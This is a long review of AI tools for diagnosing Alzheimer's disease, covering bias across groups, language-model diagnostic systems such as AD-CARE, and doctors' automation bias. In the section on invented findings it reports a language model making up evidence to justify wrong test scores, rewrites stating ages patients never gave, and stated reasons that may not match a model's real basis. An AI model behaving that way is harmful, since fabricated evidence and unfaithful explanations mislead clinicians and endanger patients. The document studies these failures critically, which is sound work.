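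*Diagnostic performance of plasma pTau217 in genetically admixed South American populations* reports that cutoffs from North America and Europe agreed well with clinical diagnoses in these populations. A single cutoff classified many more people with MCI as positive than two cutoffs did, because using two put many of them in an uncertain zone.

### Remedies and their costs

Wider recruitment is necessary whatever else developers do, because nobody can measure how well a model works for a group without enough affected people from that group. Recruiting them is slow and expensive, as the New IDEAS study showed, and it doesn't guarantee equal results, since Klingenberg and Ho both used balanced data and still found gaps between groups.

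Developers can also adapt the model to each group, as Ho and colleagues did with RegAlign. Reweighting the training data, an older method, did less well in their smaller study, *Addressing AI Bias in MRI‐Based Dementia Classification Among Hispanic Individuals* (2026), where a model trained on White participants still had an 11-point gap in missed cases after reweighting. When the researchers trained the model on Hispanic participants only, RegAlign reduced missed cases among Hispanic people but raised their false positive rate from 15.4% to 18.3%.

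Building a separate model for each population requires even more data. *Population-specific dementia risk prediction using deep transfer learning in diverse populations* reports an AUC of 0.903 for Black participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort of about half a million people. Even in a cohort that large, the confidence interval was wide, from 0.827 to 0.961.

Adjusting a model for group differences can overcorrect. *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan, 2026) measured disparity as the ratio between the sexes in how often a model gave a particular result, where 1 means equal. The correction moved the ratio from 1.167 to 0.823, which the paper reports as a reduction in disparity. But 0.823 is the same imbalance as 1.215 with the sexes reversed, so the disparity grew.

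Group-specific cutoffs take less work because they leave the model unchanged. A lower cutoff for men would let Klingenberg's network detect more men with Alzheimer's disease, but it would also cause more false alarms among healthy men. The network's ROC curves for men and women never meet, so no choice of cutoffs can give both sexes the same sensitivity and the same specificity. Klingenberg and colleagues note that separate cutoffs become impractical once patients belong to several small groups at once, such as Hispanic women over 80.

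Tran and colleagues adjusted the training labels for underdiagnosis and used a separate cutoff for each of the four patient groups at UCLA. Sensitivity was 77% to 81% in every group, compared with 39% to 53% for ordinary models. However, nobody had examined the undiagnosed patients, so the team treated related diagnoses and prescriptions as signs of Alzheimer's disease and chose cutoffs to match how common those signs were. The model flagged 19.3% of East Asian patients, although the team had assumed a prevalence of 7.4% when it adjusted the training labels. UCLA's patients may well be sicker than the general population, but if 7.4% is roughly right, many of those positives are false.

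When researchers know why a test fails, correcting for the cause is better than correcting for race. A race-specific cutoff for p-tau217 would adjust for kidney disease in Black patients with healthy kidneys and miss it in White patients who have the disease. Janelidze and colleagues found that dividing p-tau217 by the unphosphorylated form of the same protein greatly reduced the effect of kidney disease. Cousins and colleagues found in ADNI data that a blood measure of kidney function was associated with p-tau217 but not with the ratio of p-tau217 to Aβ42.

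Recalibrating the model within each group would require enough patients from every group, perhaps hundreds, judging by Ebrahim's simulations. Recalibrating to biased records would also make the predictions worse. At UCLA, it would lower the predicted risks of Black and Hispanic patients to match their recorded rates of diagnosis, which are too low because doctors missed cases.

The remaining option is to restrict the intended use to patients for whom the evidence is adequate. *Blood-based biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, a position paper from two Italian medical societies, does something similar by recommending a spinal fluid test or PET scan to confirm blood results in people with kidney disease. Clinics can apply such a restriction only if they know which patients the developer tested the model on. Carey reports in *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's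 AI technology* that this information is missing for some devices already on the US market.

Restricting use by race or ethnicity is harder to defend. It would protect patients from a model that hasn't been tested on their group, but they would still depend on doctors, who already miss the disease more often in these patients. The developer would also have less reason to collect data on them. If a developer excludes a group, its members need access to the confirming test without first needing a result from the model.

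## How reliable is a diagnosis made by a language model?

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a patient's notes and test results and write a diagnosis with reasons. In the largest test so far on Alzheimer's disease, about 85% of the diagnoses agreed with the recorded ones. But accuracy captures less of what can go wrong with a language model than with a conventional classifier, because a language model may also invent a finding, change its answer when someone rewords the notes, or give a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer.

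### From notes to a diagnosis

A language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. To get a diagnosis, software gives the model the patient's records and an instruction, called a prompt. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces the diagnosis, the reasons and any statement of confidence in this same way.

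*Cerebra* (2026), a paper on a dementia system that reads clinical notes, includes a sample patient record. Its four notes from 2022 and 2023 mention worsening memory, a score of 22 out of 30 on a cognitive test, a shrunken hippocampus, damage to small blood vessels and poor sleep. Some of these findings suggest Alzheimer's disease, while others suggest different causes. To use a conventional classifier, someone would have to turn the record into a fixed list of numbers. The classifier would apply the same formula to every patient and return the same probability whenever it was given the same numbers. A language model can use the notes as they are, including what the patient's spouse noticed.

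Developers can also let a language model run other programs, for example to measure the hippocampus on a scan. An agent is a model that plans its own steps, uses these programs and adjusts to the results. Many papers use the word more loosely, for one language model that runs several times with prompts that give it different roles, such as "neurologist" and "psychiatrist".

Language models can be less accurate than older methods. *Dementia-R1* (2026) compared dementia forecasts from seven language models with those from a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The random forest was 83.5% accurate, with an AUC of 0.91. The language models were 62% to 80% accurate, and none had an AUC above 0.84.

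### Invented findings and unstable answers

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Profiling*, used a small language model to score transcripts of cognitive tests from older Cantonese speakers in Hong Kong. The model sometimes made up evidence to justify a wrong score. It was also poor at counting. On a test that asks people to recall a list of 16 words after ten minutes, its score matched the human one for 27.9% of people and was off by 2.2 words on average, which could easily move someone across a cutoff for impairment. The match rose to 94.1% when the model only identified the words and an ordinary computer function counted them.

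The team added a second run of the model to check the first. This helped with some tasks, such as subtracting sevens, but the system accepted results that still failed the check after three rounds.

The wording of a case can also change the diagnosis. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 US medical licensing exam questions in three ways: in a doctor's language, in the first person by a patient worried about money and work, and in the first person by a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. Twelve downloadable models answered 63.5% of questions correctly in the doctor's version and 54.6% and 53.1% in the patients' versions. Three physicians checked 300 of the retellings and found no missing or altered facts.

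In one case, the patient had frontotemporal dementia. In the doctor's version, the patient had no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In one of the patient's versions, the same fact was worded as "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". With that wording, 8 of the 11 models chose dementia with Lewy bodies, a disease known for hallucinations.

The patient's voice may not be the only cause of the drop, because the patients' versions were more than twice as long as the doctor's and the software that wrote them was set to produce more varied text. The models tested were also small, and today's best might do better, although the larger models in the test were affected at least as much as the smaller ones.

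Telling the models to ignore the patient's style of speech removed only 14% of the gap. Having them first rewrite the patient's account in clinical language removed about half of it, but 34% of these rewrites stated an age the patient had not given. The stated age was typically off by eight years. Recording the wrong age is a serious error in a memory clinic, because age strongly affects the risk of dementia.

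Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a test in which Balamurali and Chen gave early chatbots transcripts of 71 people describing a picture. Google's Bard correctly identified 27.8% of the healthy people when given one prompt and 11.1% when given another. GPT-4 answered "Unsure" for more than half of the people with Alzheimer's disease under both prompts. These chatbots are outdated, but a newer model's accuracy also depends on the prompt.

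A language model's answer may also include a confidence level, such as "90% confident". The model generates this figure as text, like the rest of the answer, so researchers have to check its calibration before anyone relies on it.

### How AD-CARE works

*AD-CARE* is the most thorough attempt to turn a language model into a diagnostic system for Alzheimer's disease. It has three parts:

- The planner, a language model, works out which data are available for a patient and which tools to run.
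- The tools measure the whole brain, the hippocampus, grey matter and white matter on an MRI scan, calculate genetic risk, and forecast how the scan will change over the next 6 to 18 months.
- The coordinator, also a language model, checks the tools' results, compares them with diagnostic guidelines and example cases, and writes a report.

The report gives one of three diagnoses (normal cognition, MCI or Alzheimer's dementia), a level of confidence, and the evidence for and against. If a patient has no genetic data, the planner skips the genetic tool rather than estimating the missing data.

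The system agreed with the recorded diagnosis in 84.9% of 10,303 cases from four research cohorts and two Chinese hospitals. The table compares its accuracy with that of giving everyone the most common diagnosis. The NACC accuracy is calculated from the other figures.

| Cohort | Cases | Most common diagnosis | AD-CARE's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 5,195 | MCI, 45% | 80% |
| NACC | 1,972 | Normal, 63% | About 85% |
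| AIBL | 1,635 | Normal, 73% | 91% |
| OASIS | 822 | Normal, 86% | 99% |
| Xuanwu Hospital, Beijing | 469 | Alzheimer's, 58% | 87% |
| Sun Yat-sen University hospital, Guangzhou | 210 | Alzheimer's, 75% | 86% |

The near-perfect result in OASIS is less impressive than it looks because 86% of that cohort's cases were normal and none were MCI. ADNI is the harder test because it includes many cases of all three diagnoses.

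The team also ran eight language models on ADNI without the planner and tools. GPT-4o alone was 69.7% accurate, and AD-CARE raised this to 80.4%. GPT-5-mini, which was already 77.2% accurate, gained only 2.3 points. AD-CARE's accuracy was between 78.7% and 80.4% with all eight models, although the total cost of running them ranged from $2.77 to $70.32. So the tools and guidelines help, but they help a stronger model less. Something other than the choice of language model seems to limit accuracy to about 80%, and errors in the recorded diagnoses may be part of the reason.

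### Did AD-CARE receive the answer among its inputs?

AD-CARE's labels are the diagnoses that doctors recorded in each cohort, and its inputs include cognitive scores and assessments of daily functioning. Doctors may have used some of these scores to make the diagnosis, which would make the test partly circular.

The biggest concern is that the model may have received the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), an interview-based scale of dementia severity. All 706 normal cases in OASIS had a CDR of 0, while the Alzheimer's cases averaged 0.64, so a model that received this score could separate the two groups almost perfectly from it alone. The methods section of *AD-CARE* neither lists the CDR as an input nor excludes it. Other teams are clearer. *Dementia Etiology Diagnosis via Collaborative Meta Knowledge Enhancement* (2026) reports that its model made its predictions without the CDR, and then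 checks whether people with higher predicted probabilities had worse CDR scores.

The results from the Guangzhou hospital are somewhat reassuring, because AD-CARE was 86% accurate there even though the paper lists no CDR scores for the hospital's patients. But 75% of those cases were Alzheimer's dementia, and other cognitive scores could have influenced the diagnoses.

The tool that forecasts changes in MRI scans was trained on ADNI and OASIS-3, so it may have been tested on scans from its training data. The paper rules out leakage because the team trained no model for the study, but leakage could still come from this tool's earlier training. The team also counted repeat visits by the same person as separate cases. A model that misdiagnoses someone will often misdiagnose them again a year later, so the true margin of error is wider than the published 0.7 points either way.

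The third problem, which matters most for clinics, is that AD-CARE has no category for dementia with Lewy bodies, vascular dementia or frontotemporal dementia, and the team acknowledges that it has not shown the system works for them. Telling these diseases apart is difficult for language models too. *Large language models for neurology* describes a test in which models classified text reports generated from 615 MRI scans as Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, primary progressive aphasia (a gradual loss of language) or normal. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 55.5%, and a small model with extra training for the task had 68.4%.

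### AD-CARE's results by race and age

The team compared AD-CARE with five language models working alone, across three racial groups (Asian, Black and White) and four age groups. It measured how much accuracy, F1 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms), sensitivity and specificity varied between groups. On average, AD-CARE's results varied 21% to 68% less between racial groups and 28% to 51% less between age groups, depending on the measure.

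A model's results can vary less between groups than those of other language models and still be inadequate for some groups. The paper's table of participants leaves out race, so readers can't judge how precise the results are for each racial group. The two Chinese hospitals had 679 cases, with far more Alzheimer's dementia than the research cohorts. If they supplied many of the Asian cases, the comparison between racial groups is also partly a comparison between sites. The team did not compare results by education or language, and the recorded diagnoses may be less accurate for some groups.

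### Five doctors and 100 cases

Two neurologists and three radiologists also diagnosed 100 randomly chosen ADNI cases, first alone and then with AD-CARE's report.

| Reader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AD-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Junior neurologist | 69% | 79% |
| Senior neurologist | 77% | 83% |
| Junior radiologist | 69% | 80% |
| Intermediate radiologist | 71% | 81% |
| Senior radiologist | 76% | 85% |

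The median time per case fell from 59.1 to 23.4 seconds. The senior neurologist became about five times faster, while the intermediate radiologist's time hardly changed.

The study's design may make AD-CARE look more useful than it is. All five doctors read the cases first without the report and then with it, on the same day. By the second reading they had already seen each patient's scan and scores, so they would probably have been faster, and perhaps somewhat more accurate, even without the report. A fairer study would have varied the order and left several weeks between readings.

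A simpler possible explanation for the doctors' accuracy is that they copied AD-CARE's diagnoses. AD-CARE alone is about 80% accurate on ADNI, so a doctor who copied it every time would score about 80% if the 100 cases were typical. The three less experienced doctors scored 79%, 80% and 81%. The two senior doctors did slightly better, which suggests that they improved on AD-CARE's diagnoses, but with 100 cases a difference of three to five points could be due to chance.

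*AD-CARE* doesn't report separately how the doctors did when its advice was right and when it was wrong. The junior neurologist made ten more correct diagnoses overall, which could mean that the report corrected ten mistakes and caused none, or that it corrected twenty and caused ten. The second would be much more worrying, because doctors sometimes accept a machine's wrong answer that they would not have given themselves.

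### The Mass General Brigham agents

A language model can also screen for memory problems by reading doctors' existing notes. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, built such a tool and tested it on more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients. It looks for any sign of cognitive concern and doesn't diagnose Alzheimer's disease.

The system uses five agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a hospital to keep on its own computers. One agent reads a patient's notes and answers yes or no. A second examines the cases it missed, a third examines its false alarms, and the other two combine their suggestions into a revised prompt. The process repeats until the results reach a target or stop improving. According to CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), written by the research group behind the system, the final prompt had an F1 of 0.93 on the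 data used to refine it, compared with 0.87 for a prompt that experts had improved by hand.

The system found 91% of patients with cognitive concerns in a balanced dataset, where they made up half the patients, but only 62% in the validation data, where they made up 33%. Specificity was 98%. CLAI attributes the fall in sensitivity to "prevalence shift".

A change in prevalence alone can't change sensitivity, because sensitivity depends only on people who have the condition. Suppose a dataset has 100 affected and 100 unaffected patients, and the system finds 91 of the affected ones. Adding another 100 unaffected patients lowers the prevalence from 50% to 33%, but sensitivity stays at 91% because the system still finds 91 of the same 100 people.

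Chance is also unlikely to explain such a large fall. The study had 200 patients, and at most 66 affected patients were in the validation data, so the 62% has a margin of error of about 12 points or somewhat more. Two other explanations are more plausible. The prompt probably suited the first dataset better than new patients, because the agents had refined it by studying their mistakes on that dataset. The affected patients in the validation data may also have been harder to detect. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* reports that the system struggled when a concern appeared only in a list of problems, with no description, and that it failed to recognise some clinical signs.

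CLAI suggests adjusting the cutoff, recalibrating for prevalence and penalising some errors more heavily in training. A lower cutoff could find more patients, but only if the notes describe their symptoms. The agent that reads the notes also gives only a yes or no, so the developers would first need it to produce a usable score.

Predictive values depend on prevalence. With 62% sensitivity and 98% specificity, about 94% of positive results are correct at 33% prevalence, but only 78% at 10%. CLAI says that clinicians can trust the system when it flags a concern, which is fair at 33% prevalence but too strong at 10%. The larger problem for a screening tool is that it misses 38% of affected patients.

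Mass General Brigham reports that an independent expert re-examined the cases where the AI and the human reviewers disagreed, and sided with the AI in 58% of them. Among the apparent false negatives, the expert judged the AI's reasoning appropriate in 44%. If none of those patients had a cognitive problem, sensitivity would rise from 62% to about 74%, still well below 91%.

Even 74% may be too high. The expert judged whether the AI's answer was reasonable given the notes, which can omit a patient's memory problems. The expert also reviewed only the cases on which the AI and the reviewers disagreed. The review could therefore reclassify apparent AI errors as correct, but it had little chance of finding new errors, such as patients whom both had missed. A fairer check would have included a random sample of the cases on which they agreed, and a better one would have given the patients a cognitive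 test.

### CARE-AD's ten-year forecasts

*CARE-AD* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can predict Alzheimer's disease up to ten years before diagnosis from the medical notes of US military veterans. One model picked out sentences about possible symptoms. Another assessed them in the role of five different doctors, then combined the opinions in the role of an Alzheimer's specialist. The test set had 1,000 people who later received the diagnosis and 3,627 similar people who did not. About 98% were men.

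| Time before diagnosis | Future patients flagged | Others flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 73% | 14% | 59% |
| 1 year | 66% | 21% | 47% |
| 5 years | 46% | 35% | 26% |
| 10 years | 38% | 43% | 20% |

The ten-year forecast highlighted in the abstract was 53% accurate, compared with 26% to 45% for other ways of prompting a single language model. But the system flagged a smaller share of the people who later developed Alzheimer's disease than of those who did not, so it did no better than guessing. Predicting that nobody would develop the disease would have been 78% accurate. Beating the other methods is also weak evidence that the system works, because they were so poor that reversing every answer from the worst one would have been 74% accurate.

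The shorter forecasts are informative, but the one-day result is probably too good. Li and colleagues found that some patients were diagnosed before the date of the billing code, so the notes may have mentioned the diagnosis. In every row, the team also usually counted it as a positive prediction when the specialist role gave no clear answer, for example because it recommended more tests. That is defensible for screening, but it means readers can't tell how often the system had no answer.

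### Newer models

AD-CARE, CARE-AD and the Mass General Brigham system used language models from 2024 or 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested some of them on general medical cases in which the model had to ask questions and choose clinical actions as well as make a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5.5 made the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%. But they made the right diagnosis, asked all the necessary questions and chose all the necessary actions in only 28.8% and 24.3% of cases, respectively.

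The gap would matter in a memory clinic, even though these were not dementia cases. A model might diagnose Alzheimer's disease because it is so common, without any check for hallucinations or a vitamin deficiency. It would be right for most patients but would miss those with another disease or a treatable cause.

Newer versions of a model are usually better, but not in every respect. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found that Google's Gemini improved from 39.3% in its first version to 77.6% in version 2.5. In *KlinikeBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 was as good at diagnosis as Claude Opus 5, but it scored lower on asking the necessary questions (84.4%, down from 89.9%). On the same measure, Gemini's Flash models fell from 76.6% in version 3.5 to 67.1% in version 3.7, then recovered to 76.5% in version 3.8. An automatic update could therefore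 make a model worse at something a hospital had already validated.

### What a validation study must add

Like any other model, a language model needs external validation, calibration and results for each patient group. Because its answers can vary between runs, researchers should also run every case several times, with the settings the clinic will use, and report how often the diagnosis changes. The confidence intervals in *AD-CARE* come from resampling cases, so they don't include this variation.

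Consistent answers aren't necessarily correct. Suppose two models each get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time. The first is always right about the same 80 of 100 patients and always wrong about the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of being right about any patient on any run. Taking the majority answer from five runs would raise the second model's accuracy to about 94%. The first model's accuracy would stay at 80%, and its 20 wrong answers would look reliable because they would be the same on every run.

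Researchers should also reword the cases, as Singh and colleagues did, and use notes from more than one kind of doctor. To test how the model handles incomplete records, they can remove the scan, the blood test or the cognitive scores from the same case and compare the answers. *AD-CARE* claims that accuracy stays stable even for patients with only cognitive data, but every case in the study had an MRI scan, and the results section doesn't report accuracy according to which data were available. Researchers should test contradictory records separately. If one note records no hallucinations and another records that the patient sees children in the garden whom nobody else can see, the model should report the conflict instead of silently choosing one version.

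The cases used to test a language model must be new to it. Language models learn from much of the public internet, which includes exam questions and published case reports. Singh and colleagues found that 12% of the values their models invented when rewriting a case matched the original exam question, which suggests the models sometimes reproduced it from their training data. Private hospital records, or cases written after the model's training ended, are safer test cases.

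A study's results apply only to the version of the model it tested, with the same prompt, tools and settings. A hospital can easily keep that version unchanged if the model runs on its own computers, as Llama can. This is harder with models that a company hosts, such as the eight that AD-CARE used, because the company may change or withdraw them. The hospital then has to repeat at least part of the validation. *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence in ADRD* (Breithaupt, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also calls for continuous monitoring once a system is in use, to catch any drift in its performance.

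*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that evaluating an agent requires checking its whole path of decisions and actions, not just the final diagnosis. If a tool measures the hippocampus incorrectly and the language model does not use the result, the diagnosis may still be right, but the same error could make the next patient's diagnosis wrong.

Finally, the reasons a model gives for its diagnosis need checking. Breithaupt and colleagues favour language models partly because doctors can verify an interpretation of a patient's history, but not a pattern that only a machine can detect. This advantage depends on the stated reasons being true. *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* required exact quotations from the record, which makes the facts easier to check because software can easily detect a quotation that doesn't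 appear in the notes.

Even when a model's explanation includes a true finding, that finding may not be the reason for its answer. Singh and colleagues cite earlier research in which something influenced a model's answer but did not appear in its explanation. To test for this, researchers can remove the finding the model gave as its main reason and run the case again. If the explanation gives a shrunken hippocampus as the main reason, but the diagnosis and confidence stay the same when the hippocampus is normal, the explanation is misleading. Doctors in AD-CARE's reader study spent a median of 23 seconds on a case, which is too little time to discover this, so developers have to test for it before the system reaches the clinic.

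## What happens to doctors' judgement when the AI is wrong?

Developers usually expect a doctor to check the AI's answer, and legal duties on human oversight depend on that check. In experiments, doctors catch many of the AI's errors but also give up some correct diagnoses after the AI gives a wrong one. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The best evidence on it comes from outside dementia, mainly from studies of skin disease, X-rays, mammograms, tissue samples and written cases in general medicine. A few studies have looked at dementia specialists and scan readers, but none deliberately included wrong advice to see what the doctors would do.

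### Accepting, overlooking and rejecting

A doctor can respond badly to an AI in three ways:

- Accepting wrong advice. For example, a doctor suspects dementia with Lewy bodies, the AI's answer is Alzheimer's disease, and the doctor switches. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* calls this an error of commission.
- Missing what the AI missed, or an error of omission. The AI marks nothing on an MRI scan, so the doctor looks less carefully and overlooks a small stroke.
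- Rejecting correct advice. The doctor keeps a wrong diagnosis although the AI's was right.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts errors of commission and omission as automation bias. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice from the AI, which can harm a patient just as much.

To measure how a wrong AI answer affects doctors' judgement, researchers need to know what the doctors would have decided without the AI, because some who agree with a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw a wrong prediction in 120 readings and gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them (78%). Only 12 of the 93 were changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. In the other 81, the pathologist was also wrong about the case without the AI, so the 78%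 figure overstates automation bias.

Two rates describe how a doctor responds to the AI's answers. Adoption is how often the doctor switches to the AI's answer when the doctor was wrong and the AI is right. Resistance is how often the doctor keeps the original answer when the doctor was right and the AI is wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. A doctor who copies every AI answer has 100% adoption and 0% resistance, and one who ignores the AI has the reverse.

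### Why doctors go along with a wrong answer

Doctors can reasonably trust a tool that is usually right. But if 95 of its 100 answers are correct, a doctor who checks them all carefully will find nothing wrong 95 times, and will find it hard to stay alert for the other five. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this automation complacency and notes that it is worst with highly reliable systems.

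*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, so the gaps overstate the harm from wrong ones. Even so, experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled.

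Time pressure makes checking harder. Hospitals often buy AI to save time, but a doctor who carefully checks every answer may save none. The evidence on how much time pressure matters is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, found that wrong AI advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to worsen the resulting loss of accuracy.

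A language model can explain a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one, and a busy doctor may take good writing as a sign of a correct diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but reports no study that tested it directly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes some evidence against it. In that research, experienced physicians mostly resisted wrong advice with fluent explanations, while laypeople were more easily persuaded. However, the physicians gave in more often if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

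In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice, whether the researchers told them it came from an AI or from a human colleague. A hospital therefore won't necessarily solve this problem by replacing an AI's second opinion with a person's.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by AI errors (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

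*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. She also had antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI recommended a diagnosis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the motor nerves. It cited a result from an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity, but the case included no such result.

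Three physicians scored the participants' diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

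These averages include the three cases for which both groups had good advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the planted errors lowered the score on those cases by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice may be larger.

The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm done by the AI's errors, not the net effect of using AI. Even the flawed advice helped these physicians on average if they would have scored 65% on their own, but it hurt them if they would have scored 80%. In practice, the harm would also depend on how often the AI is wrong, and few hospitals would knowingly use one that was wrong half the time. Everyone took the 20-hour training course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but the AI's errors still misled physicians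 who had taken it.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a language model made on its own. Their system, CORA, searches medical texts and shows the passages behind its answer as citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and gave a final answer.

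With CORA's advice, the physicians' accuracy across the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Going by the paper's counts, wrong advice explains only 17 of those 23 changes. In the other six, the physician dropped a right answer that CORA had also given, perhaps because of second thoughts or a slip. CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time.

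Adoption was 64.3% and resistance was 64.6%. So these physicians weren't following CORA blindly, but they still gave in to about a third of the wrong answers that contradicted their own correct ones. Their behaviour depended heavily on the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
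| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between them, but its cause is less certain. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to rate a citation as supportive and to switch. The study also had no group that reconsidered each question without CORA, so some of the 110 corrections might have happened anyway.

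Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. In a memory clinic, a guideline passage that lists memory loss and a shrunken hippocampus as signs of Alzheimer's disease could easily seem to support that diagnosis in a patient who has Lewy body disease, because such patients can have both signs. The citation would be genuine and the quotation exact, so software that checks quotations would find nothing wrong.

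Pictures that explain an AI's prediction can also fail to help clinicians recognise a bad model. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased AI. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7%. Some clinicians also saw which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with the biased AI as 63.9%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. When the AI was not deliberately biased, predictions with explanations raised accuracy by more than four points over the clinicians' unaided level.

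### Missing what the AI missed

An AI can also mislead a doctor by marking nothing. In 2026, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers who used a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The readers read the cases alone, then again six weeks later with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

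Readers' eye movements changed only slightly when the AI had missed a cancer. They fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. Those changes seem too small to explain the large drop in sensitivity. A plausible explanation is that many readers still looked at the cancer but decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

The readers coped better with false alarms. On healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, their specificity was 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Chen's team concluded that manufacturers should focus more on avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. But this was a pilot study. The AI had missed the cancer in only 14 of the 60 cases, and errors were far more common than in real screening.

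The equivalent risk in dementia is greatest for diseases that a model was not built to detect. AD-CARE, for example, does not diagnose Lewy body disease, so a doctor who has come to rely on its report to list every possible diagnosis may not ask about hallucinations, a symptom of that disease.

### What happened in memory clinics

*Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression* (Bruun, Frederiksen and colleagues, 2019) is the closest study to ordinary dementia care. Eight clinicians at four European memory clinics forecast whether 429 patients would get worse. Some patients had MCI, and the others had subjective cognitive decline, meaning they complained of poor memory but did normally on tests. The clinicians made each forecast first without software and then again, typically about a month later, with a tool called PredictND. It compares a patient's data with those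 of people with and without Alzheimer's disease and gives a score from 0 to 1.

The clinicians changed 56 forecasts after seeing the tool's score. The patients' later diagnoses showed that 29 changes were right and 27 were wrong. The clinicians' accuracy was 76% without the tool and 77% with it. The tool alone was 79% accurate, but 345 of the 429 patients did not progress, so forecasting no progression for every patient would have been 80% accurate.

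Accuracy changed little, but the mix of errors shifted. With the tool, the clinicians' sensitivity fell from 67% to 60%, while their specificity rose from 79% to 81%. They missed about six more of the 84 patients who got worse and wrongly forecast decline for about eight fewer of the others. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the clinic uses the forecast.

The clinicians' confidence also rose, by an average of 4 points on a 100-point scale, although their accuracy barely changed. For 106 patients, their confidence in the forecast rose by a level, for example from moderate to high, and 23 of those forecasts were wrong. *Potential New Approaches for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* reports a similar result when clinicians used PredictND to diagnose the cause of a patient's symptoms. They changed 13% of diagnoses and became more confident, but not significantly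 more accurate.

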